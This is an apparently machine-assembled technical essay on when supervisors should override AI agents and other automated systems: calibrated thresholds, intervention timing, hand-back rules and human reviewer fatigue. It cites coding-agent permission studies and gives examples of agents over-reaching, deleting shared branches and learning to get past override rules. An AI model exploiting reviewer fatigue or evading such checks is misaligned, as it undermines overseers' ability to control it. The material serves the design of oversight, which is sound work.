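Accumulating evidence takes time. In the mathematics tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a sequential method called e-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions than a single calibrated threshold, but much later than the threshold, which typically raised its alarm about halfway through a solution. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit when that limit was 5% or 10%. In the SWE-bench test, LeBet couldn't stop a run before step 50, so it may save money on a hopeless task but wouldn't prevent a single command from deleting shared branches.

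### Changing agents, new conditions and rare disasters

A calibrated threshold's guarantee applies to the agent that produced the calibration runs. If the agent is still learning, its later runs are not exchangeable with earlier ones, and the guarantee no longer holds unless someone recalibrates the threshold. The problem is worse when the agent benefits from getting past the rule, as in Road Runner, because calibration on its earlier behaviour doesn't cover the states it learns to reach. Overrides also change how a run unfolds, so recordings made without them may not represent what happens once the rule is active.

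New surroundings have a similar effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates alarms for robots on successful runs of familiar tasks, then uses them on new tasks, where it acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately. People notice when false alarms multiply, as they did for some detectors in the towel-folding and wiping tests, but a rise in the miss rate may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

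Very rare disasters are a problem even if conditions stay the same. If a danger occurs once in 100,000 actions, collecting the 99 examples needed for a 1% limit on misses would mean checking almost ten million actions. The limit would also apply to dangers overall, so the 1% that are missed could include the worst ones.

Designers have no data for calibrating a classifier's risk estimates for a kind of disaster that has never been recorded. In principle, they can still set the threshold by comparing the harm of the two errors. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, the supervisor should override at a probability of about one in a million. But nobody can check from a few hundred test cases whether a classifier can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. For actions that could cause such a disaster, the designer can require a person's approval whatever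 the score, instead of setting a threshold.

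## When to step in, how much to change, and when to hand control back

The cost rule for thresholds compares overriding an action now with never overriding it, but a supervisor can often wait a moment and look again. Waiting may show that the agent has the situation under control, but it also leaves less time for a rescue.

### The price of waiting

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is heading for harm, and let $c_F$ and $c_M$ again be the costs of a false alarm and a missed danger. Suppose an override now would certainly work. If the supervisor waits one step, it will know whether the danger is real, but a rescue will then work only with probability $r$. Waiting is cheaper when

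$$p\,(1-r)\,c_M < (1-p)\,c_F.$$

Suppose the probability of harm is 10% and a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that weighs only these two errors would override at any probability above about 1%. But if a rescue one step later still works 95% of the time, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 false alarms, compared with 0.9 for overriding now. If the later rescue works only 80% of the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 2 false alarms, and the supervisor should override now.

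The last moment for rescue is the latest time at which starting the fallback still prevents the harm. A car travelling at 90 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.5 seconds at its initial speed. If the car is 6 seconds from a stopped lorry at that speed, automatic braking can start as late as 3.5 seconds from now.

In case E, the last moment to step in comes just before the delete command runs, and the agent can pause there while the supervisor finds out more. In case D, it came at the mouth of the valley, long before the crash. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* lists flying into a box canyon among the accidents that the pilot cannot prevent by reacting later. A rule that examines only the final step will miss such dangers, so it has to predict far enough ahead to step in while the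 fallback still works.

### A system that acts late on purpose

Two aviation systems show how designers have handled this choice. In both, a program supervises a human pilot, the reverse of most earlier examples, but the timing problem is the same.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system stays inactive.

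The fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The program continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this recovery began immediately, and compares it with a profile of the highest terrain ahead. It starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the profile. A pilot can therefore dive steeply at a hillside without triggering the system, as long as the recovery would still clear the hillside.

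The last safe moment to step in depends on which fallbacks are available. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes a system for heavy aircraft that predicts three or five escape paths. It waits until all of them would end in a collision, then flies the one with the longest time left, with a safety margin. Adding a path can make the last safe moment later but never earlier, because the aircraft needs only one path that works.

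The system was designed to act late because earlier warning systems had failed. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate. Warnings had to come early to give pilots time to react, so many came when nothing was wrong, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. Warnings also couldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

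In test flights, Burns's team found that pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. The designers set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which leaves pilots free to fly as they normally would. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is probably disoriented or unconscious, so the system can step in without measuring the pilot's condition.

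Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The system can act this late only because it can start the recovery itself and predict a fighter's path over mapped terrain very accurately.

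### Computing the timing from costs

In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos describe ACAS X, which they developed as a successor to TCAS. All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry TCAS to avoid mid-air collisions. Both systems issue instructions to climb or descend, which the pilot carries out.

The designers of ACAS X assign a large penalty to a near-collision, a small penalty to an alert, and further penalties to reversing or strengthening an instruction. A program then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In each situation, it finds which choice among climbing, descending and giving no alert has the lowest total penalty, assuming the best choices at every later step. The system can still give an alert a second later if it gives none now, so the calculation includes the value of waiting.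 The aircraft looks up the results in a table once a second.

Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate such a table with a simplified example. When the two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be best to wait and see which ends up higher. This avoids some needless alerts, as well as instructions that the system would have to reverse. With less than 5 seconds left, the system gives no alert, because the example assumes that a pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond. An alert that late couldn't help and would only add the penalty for alerting. The real version allows for a range of response times, so a late alert may still be worthwhile.

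In simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the designers had not included these approaches in the model. A rule that decides when to step in by weighing expected outcomes depends on how accurately its model predicts them.

That includes predictions of what people will do. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling the pilot to climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues say TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected this and reversed its instruction to the other aircraft.

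### When the fallback is a person

A person needs time to take over from an AI. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The paper cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

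The car that is 6 seconds from the lorry can wait 3.5 seconds before braking automatically. But if a driver has to brake instead and needs 2.72 seconds to start, the car has to alert them within 0.78 seconds.

Drivers also need time after their first deliberate movement to regain full control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about 7 seconds in total. A driver who needs all of that time before braking properly will hit the lorry even if the car alerts them immediately. The one-second forecast that Zhang and Cho tested would be too short for most drivers.

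Some drivers take far longer than average to take over, so a time budget that suits the average driver leaves the slowest ones in danger. Some cars allow less time than even the average driver needs. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two vehicles that prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

A takeover request can come too early. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve when drivers have some spare time to take over, but get worse when they have too much. Drivers may also mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, much as pilots ignored the F-16's warnings. The review proposes adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time, but says this approach needs more research.

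Calling a human early also requires predicting further ahead, which is usually less reliable, so a human fallback tends to mean more false alarms. A car can gain some time by slowing down while it waits for the driver, but a coding agent can usually stop before running a command and wait as long as the user needs.

### Full takeover, minimal correction and blending

Once a supervisor steps in, it can change the action completely or only in part. In a full takeover, the fallback replaces the agent's action. In a minimal correction, the supervisor picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. In blending, it mixes the agent's action $a$ with the fallback's action $a_F$:

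$$a_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_F,$$

where $\lambda$ is the fallback's share of control.

Suppose a traffic cone stands in the lane and the car must steer at least 0.3 to either side to miss it. The agent steers slightly left, at −0.1, and the fallback would swerve right.

| Method | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No override | −0.1 | Hits the cone |
| Full takeover | 0.4 | Passes on the right |
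| Minimal correction | −0.3 | Just passes on the left |
| Equal blend | 0.15 | Hits the cone |

Blending the AI's action with the supervisor's fails when a mixture of the two is unacceptable, just as averaging an expert's left and right swerves around an obstacle would steer straight into it. Blending is safer when every mixture is acceptable, such as when the two actions are different levels of braking.

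Minimal correction keeps as much of the agent's plan as possible, but the corrected action is often at the edge of what is safe. If the cone is slightly wider than the supervisor estimated, the car hits it. A designer can add a margin, but the supervisor will then make larger and more frequent corrections.

A version of Auto GCAS for older F-16s came close to blending. The planes had analog flight computers, so engineers could not simply hand control to new software. In the design that Griffin and colleagues describe, the computer adds recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal inputs. The system must therefore be able to cancel those inputs, because a disoriented pilot could otherwise work against the recovery.

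### The acceptable action nearest to the user's

Researchers have tested a version of minimal correction in shared autonomy, where a person and a program control a machine together. The person proposes each action, and the program decides whether to change it.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to estimate the value of each action, $Q(s,a)$. The program doesn't know the person's goal, such as where to land, so it treats the person's input as an extra observation and learns what it implies. It then carries out the action most similar to the person's among those that satisfy

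$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*).$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action according to the program, and $Q'$ is an action's value minus the value of the worst action available. The tolerance $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the program always takes the best action, to 1, where the person's action is always used.

Suppose four actions have values of 0, 4, 8 and 10, and the person chooses the one worth 4. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the limit is 4 and the choice stands. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the limit is 7, so the program picks whichever of the two best actions is more like the person's.

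The argument for staying close to the person's input is that people steer by watching the effects of their commands. If the program keeps ignoring those commands, people can't learn from the results, and their commands get worse.

One drawback is that the limit depends on the worst action available. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9.9, the program blocks the worst one at any $\alpha$ below 1, even though the loss is trivial. If the values are 0, −500 and −1,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 allows the action worth −500. A fixed limit on the loss, as in the value-gap rule, would avoid both problems, but the designer would have to choose it in units of reward.

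Reddy and colleagues first tested the method with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft at a marked site.

| Simulated pilot | Successes alone | Successes with help | Crashes alone | Crashes with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change action | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Often picks a wrong action | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Only steers sideways | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

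Without a pilot, the program succeeded in only 3% of attempts, because it didn't know where to land.

Twelve people then played 30 rounds with the program's help and 30 without it. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, every participant succeeded more often and crashed less often with help. The human and program together landed at the right site more often than the program alone, but they also crashed more often. Participants found the help somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

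In another study, four people landed a real drone while pointing its camera at a chosen object. They did better with a program's help, but the study provides little evidence about minimal correction because the person and the program took turns in full control. Reddy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. People typically turned the drone to face the object and then let the program fly it to the landing pad.

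*Safety with Agency* (Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) supports small corrections more directly. Its supervisor, tested on people driving in a realistic racing simulator, uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the car is from danger and limits how quickly that margin may shrink. For example, if each step may use up at most a fifth of the margin, a margin of 10 can fall to 8 and then to 6.4. Corrections therefore begin early and stay small, whereas many conventional safety filters wait and then correct abruptly.

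Drivers were safer and more satisfied with this help than without it, and they did not feel less in control. They also rated it higher than a conventional filter for control, comfort and satisfaction. This seems to conflict with the experience of F-16 pilots, who wanted no interference until the last moment. The difference may be that racing drivers are often near the limit and feel each abrupt correction, while pilots should almost never need a recovery.

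Minimal correction is harder to apply to software. In case E, the closest safe command might delete only the branches on the user's machine. But often no harmless command is close to the dangerous one, so the supervisor has to stop the action or ask.

### Why the level for return should be stricter

The simplest rule hands control back to the AI at the same threshold that triggers a takeover, but if the signal hovers around that threshold, control passes back and forth.

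Suppose the signal over eight steps is 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.47, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.18. If the human takes over above 0.5 and the agent resumes below it, control changes hands six times. If the agent resumes only below 0.2, control changes hands twice, at the second step and the last. The human then acts for six consecutive steps instead of three separate ones. Control engineers call this gap between the two levels hysteresis. A thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

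*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds on SafeDAgger, which predicts whether an agent's action will differ from the expert's. LazyDAgger uses the same prediction to call the human, but sets a stricter threshold for handing control back. Once the human is acting, it compares the human's actual action, rather than a prediction, with the agent's proposal, and the agent resumes only when the distance between the two falls below that threshold. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's actions so that the agent sees corrections in more situations.

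On three simulated robots with a trained program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger switched control 46% to 79% less often than SafeDAgger. A real robot also made ten attempts with each method to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with help from a human supervisor. Neither method learned or added noise during these attempts.

| Method | Successes | Changes of control | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
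| No human help | 0 | None | None |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

The two methods called for help in the same way, so the difference in their results is evidence for the hand-back rule. SafeDAgger often returned control before the robot was past the difficult part, and five of its attempts ran out of moves. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stricter level and how much from using the human's actual action. In simulation, using the prediction instead made the results worse on two of the three robots, so using the actual action probably accounts for some of the gain.

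A good hand-back rule can't make up for a failure to call the supervisor when the robot needs help. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened this way. The method also assumes that the robot can pause while control changes hands, which a car on a motorway cannot do.

ThriftyDAgger triggers a takeover based on novelty and risk, and it returns control to the robot only when two conditions hold. The distance between the human's and the robot's actions must be below its average on the states where the human has acted, and the estimated risk must be below the median for the states the robot has visited. With a 1% budget, a familiar state triggers a takeover only if its risk is in the top 1%, but control returns only if the risk is in the lower half. Hoque and colleagues include the distance condition because a small distance suggests that the state is familiar, and they trust the risk estimate only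 in familiar states.

### Handing control back for good

Too many overrides can also be a problem for software agents. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to supervise language-model agents on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools and talks to a user. At each turn, the controller decides whether the agent should ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then writes the message or command.

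To train the controller, Liu and colleagues copied the simulation at 1,036 decision points and tried every available kind of action. They forced the action for one turn, then let the original agent finish the task alone. They scored the 3,115 resulting outcomes for success, cost and critical errors, meaning irreversible actions taken without the required permission.

When the controller stayed active throughout, it intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the agent's score by 0.0707 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then added a stopping rule. If the controller chose the same kind of action three times in a row, it gave up control before the third took effect, and the agent finished the task alone. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points, and the agent scored 0.0344 higher than it did unsupervised.

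The way the researchers collected the training data may explain the difference. Each outcome shows what happens if the controller intervenes once and the agent then continues alone. If the controller keeps intervening, later actions come from a different policy, so the estimated values no longer apply, as with the warehouse cart.

Handing control back sooner worked at least as well. The table shows the gain for different numbers of repeated choices, on the task families used in development and on 89 new families.

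| Repeated choices before return | Gain, development tasks | Gain, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0376 | 0.0355 |
| 3 | 0.0358 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.0353 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0119 | −0.0072 |

The gains are uncertain. When Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between families of tasks, the 95% interval for the main result ran from −0.0189 to 0.0804, so the true effect could be zero. All the usable results come from one benchmark. The results also leave unclear how much the controller's judgement contributes. A simple schedule that always forced the same kind of action, about as often as the controller intervened, gained 0.0082, and the controller's lead over it was too small to distinguish from chance.

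The supervised agents scored higher than the unsupervised ones but also made more critical errors. Liu and colleagues describe the result as being about task competence, not safety. Three repeated choices show only that the controller has settled on one kind of action, whereas LazyDAgger checks that the agent agrees with the human before returning control. Because the controller hands back control permanently, nothing would stop the agent if it later tried to delete the shared branches in case E. A designer could use such a rule for advice on how to do a task and keep a separate check on irreversible actions running until the end.

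## What the rule asks of the human supervisor

Each request the rule sends to the supervisor takes up some of their time. It can also affect how carefully they examine the next request, which is harder to measure than the time spent. Sending requests too often may therefore lead to worse answers.

### Counting the burden

Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the average number of actions the human takes in each one, and $L$ is the delay from switching control to the human and back. Both $L$ and $I$ are in steps, with one action per step.

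The delay in switching control to the human determines whether a few long takeovers are better than many short ones. When a single robot was learning to thread a ring over a peg with SafeDAgger, the human took over 3.89 times and performed 19.8 actions per successful attempt. With ThriftyDAgger, the human took over 0.88 times but performed 43.6 actions. If switching takes no time, ThriftyDAgger's burden on the human is more than twice SafeDAgger's. The two are about equal at a delay of 8 steps, and at longer delays SafeDAgger's is higher.

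The formula doesn't count time spent watching, so under a supervisor-gated rule, someone who watches a robot for an hour without touching the controls has a burden of zero. This omission matters most when one person supervises several agents.

### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues tested that situation with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots threading rings. Each person used four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. With the three agent-gated methods, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime called them to a robot. If several robots needed help, they waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor-gated method, participants had no card game. They watched all three robots on video and decided themselves when to take over.

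The table shows averages per session. The last column assumes a switching delay of 10 steps, a value chosen for illustration rather than measured. With no delay, the burden equals the number of human actions.

| Method | Robot successes | Card pairs found | Takeovers | Human actions | Burden with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234 | 455 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 220 | 320 |
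| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179 | 258 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | No game | 10.6 | 198 | 304 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. With the assumed delay, answering SafeDAgger's requests would take 455 steps of the person's time in a 350-step session, so one person couldn't keep up with three robots.

The card game was meant to show how interruptions affect other work, but most of ThriftyDAgger's advantage there came from leaving people more time to play. Participants spent about 448 of 613 seconds steering robots with SafeDAgger, and 365 of 626 with ThriftyDAgger. In the remaining time, they found about 6.4 pairs per minute with SafeDAgger and 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger. Switching tasks may have slowed SafeDAgger players by making them forget where the cards were, but participants found only about 6.5 pairs per minute with LazyDAgger, which interrupted them less than half as often as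 SafeDAgger.

Participants rated SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two methods. They felt that SafeDAgger's robots kept interrupting them for help in very similar situations.

Deciding when to take over is harder when a person has to watch several robots. With one robot, HG-DAgger, which leaves that decision to the person, worked about as well as ThriftyDAgger. With three, it produced 5.1 successes to ThriftyDAgger's 9.2, even though participants had nothing else to do. They also took over more often and performed more actions than with ThriftyDAgger, so they weren't neglecting the robots. Hoque and colleagues report that participants found it hard to keep track of all three at once, and a person steering one robot can easily miss the moment when another starts to go wrong.

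Programmers now supervise software agents in much the same way. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. The robot study was small, and its sessions lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, so it can't show how people's attention holds up over a working day.

### Approving one command at a time

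A permission prompt in a coding agent is an agent-gated call with a very short takeover, in which the person reads a command and clicks a button. $I$ is about 1, but $C$ can reach dozens or hundreds a day. A person can reduce the burden by clicking without reading, which would count as an improvement under the formula.

Anthropic tested how well people check these permission prompts in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

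Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Having a person review whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the share of planted commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier allowed 116 of the planted commands, and testers stopped 6 of those. If human and classifier errors had been independent, testers would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

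With over a thousand testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance is not a serious concern. The study's design is a greater concern. Testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

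Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show how any individual's performance changed. The drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and some of it may have occurred because those who had already answered 50 prompts included more fast clickers, rather than because of the prompts themselves.

The classifier's 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-positive rate for the same sessions, because a rule that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic published in March came from other commands and an earlier version of the classifier. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they didn't test the classifier's main weakness, which is judging what the user has consented to.

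Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making auto mode the default, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss because of these problems. The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts in unfamiliar work miss most dangers, but it doesn't measure how well a careful programmer does. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

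### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't show whether they are paying attention, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve almost all the commands if almost all of them were safe. The planted commands are therefore better evidence than the approval rate, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click by reflex.

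Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the product can get people to push back. But plans come up less often than permission prompts, describe a whole piece of work and give people something to have an opinion about. Users may also reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

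Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users who find a rule burdensome may therefore tend to work without one.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and reading the prompt more carefully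 wouldn't reveal that code.

### Experience and scrutiny

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Newer users let all actions run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they haven't simply become careless.

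This replaces an agent-gated rule with a supervisor-gated one, which has the problems already seen with three robots. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption can put a task back on course, but it may come too late to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

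Independent survey evidence is less reassuring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%, compared with 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

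Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report approving actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and approving a harmless action without close review may be sensible.

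The survey also shows that the burden formula leaves out much of the work of supervision. Half of the developers said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The hardest activities were understanding code they had not written and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

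Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. They acknowledge that the rising approval rate could be rational. Their data also concern finished code, which a team can usually correct later, not commands that take effect at once.

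### Alarms, silence and what people learn from them

Researchers use several names for a decline in attention. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare events as a long watch goes on. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to alarms after many false ones. Alarm fatigue, a term familiar from hospitals, occurs when staff hear so many alarms that they ignore them or respond late.

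The fall in the tester study could be either a vigilance decrement or a cry-wolf effect, because every prompt before the planted one was harmless, so time on the task and the number of needless prompts rose together. Breaks or a change of reviewer should help with a vigilance decrement, while a cry-wolf effect calls for fewer false alarms. The F-16 warnings that pilots learned to ignore are a clearer example of the cry-wolf effect.

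Permission screens had similar problems before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few users paid attention to or understood permission screens during installation, and that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. It adds that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

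Missed dangers and false alarms affect people's behaviour differently. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. A cautious rule flags 95 of the dangerous actions and 990 safe ones. A lenient rule flags 60 dangerous actions and 10 safe ones.

| | Cautious rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged action is dangerous | 9% | 86% |
| Chance that an unflagged action is dangerous | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 250 |

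A person working under the cautious rule learns that most alarms are false and has less reason to examine the next one. Alarms under the lenient rule deserve a quick response, but the rule misses more problems, so a person who knows this has to keep watching between alarms, which is the work the rule was supposed to remove. Human-factors researchers use "compliance" for responding to alarms and "reliance" for relaxing when there are none.

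The two kinds of trust probably adjust at different speeds. A false alarm interrupts the person, who can often see at once that the action was harmless, while a miss goes unnoticed until someone discovers the damage, and may never be traced to the rule. People can therefore keep trusting a silent monitor long after they should have stopped.

One experiment suggests that more accurate alarms don't necessarily make supervisors respond better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

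| Permission design | Average prompts | Over-reaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model selected all 7 over-reaching actions and only 3 others for human approval, so 70% of its prompts concerned over-reach, compared with 39% when every action needed approval. People still blocked no more over-reach with the model-based design. They blocked less when they set rules in advance than in either of the other designs, although the difference from the model-based design was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the rules they set were "ask", and they then approved the action when the prompt appeared.

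Eighteen actions may be too few for participants to get tired or learn how reliable the prompts are, so Yan's results don't rule out a cry-wolf effect over a longer period. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the request but might well have been welcome.

The people in this experiment blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because over-reach was common in their tasks, while each tester saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones. The earlier calculation about base rates applies to people as well as classifiers, because someone who expects nearly every request to be safe needs stronger evidence before refusing one. But the participants, tasks and actions also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the base rate.

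### Accuracy that depends on the rule

If people become less accurate as prompts multiply, a designer can't treat the supervisor's error rate as fixed. Oversight stops a dangerous action only if the rule flags it and the supervisor then refuses it. Prompting more often would flag more dangerous actions, but the supervisor would be more likely to approve them by mistake.

Suppose a broad rule flags 90% of dangerous commands but sends the user well over 50 prompts per session, while a narrow rule flags 70% and sends only a few. If the user stops 17% of the flagged dangerous commands under either rule, they stop 15% of all dangerous commands with the broad rule and 12% with the narrow one. But if their accuracy falls to 5% under the broad rule, as it did late in the testers' sessions, they stop only 4.5% with that rule, so the narrow rule is better.

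Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, about two thirds of them risky enough to need approval or a block. A language model scored most of the actions, and the rule sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After $n$ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a danger was

$$r(n)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\,n-K)\big),$$

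where $K$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $K=25$, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Requests before tiring, $K$ | Share of actions sent to reviewer at best setting | Dangers let through at best setting | Dangers let through if reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
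| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the reviewer let through more dangerous actions when asked about every action than when asked about roughly two thirds of them. Turan assumed how the reviewer's accuracy would decline instead of measuring it in people, and the result depends on that assumption. If accuracy fell slowly enough, sending every action to the reviewer would still be best. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on.

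The cost rule for thresholds can take this into account. If a call to a person prevents harm with probability $r$, calling is worthwhile when the probability of danger, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{c_F+h}{c_F+r\,c_M},$$

where $c_F$, $c_M$ and $h$ are again the costs of a false alarm, a missed danger and the person's time. In case E, these were 1, 480 and 5 minutes, which gave a threshold of 1.2% with a perfect supervisor. If the supervisor stops only 17% of dangers, it rises to about 7%, and at 5% it reaches 24%. A higher threshold means fewer calls, and fewer calls may in turn make the supervisor more accurate, so the designer has to find a threshold and an accuracy that fit each other.

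How the agent words its request may also matter. If the agent in case E shows the delete command and asks for approval, a tired user can click "yes", but if it asks whether the user meant the branches on their own machine or the shared ones, the user has to choose. None of these studies tests that difference directly, but Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for those that can't.

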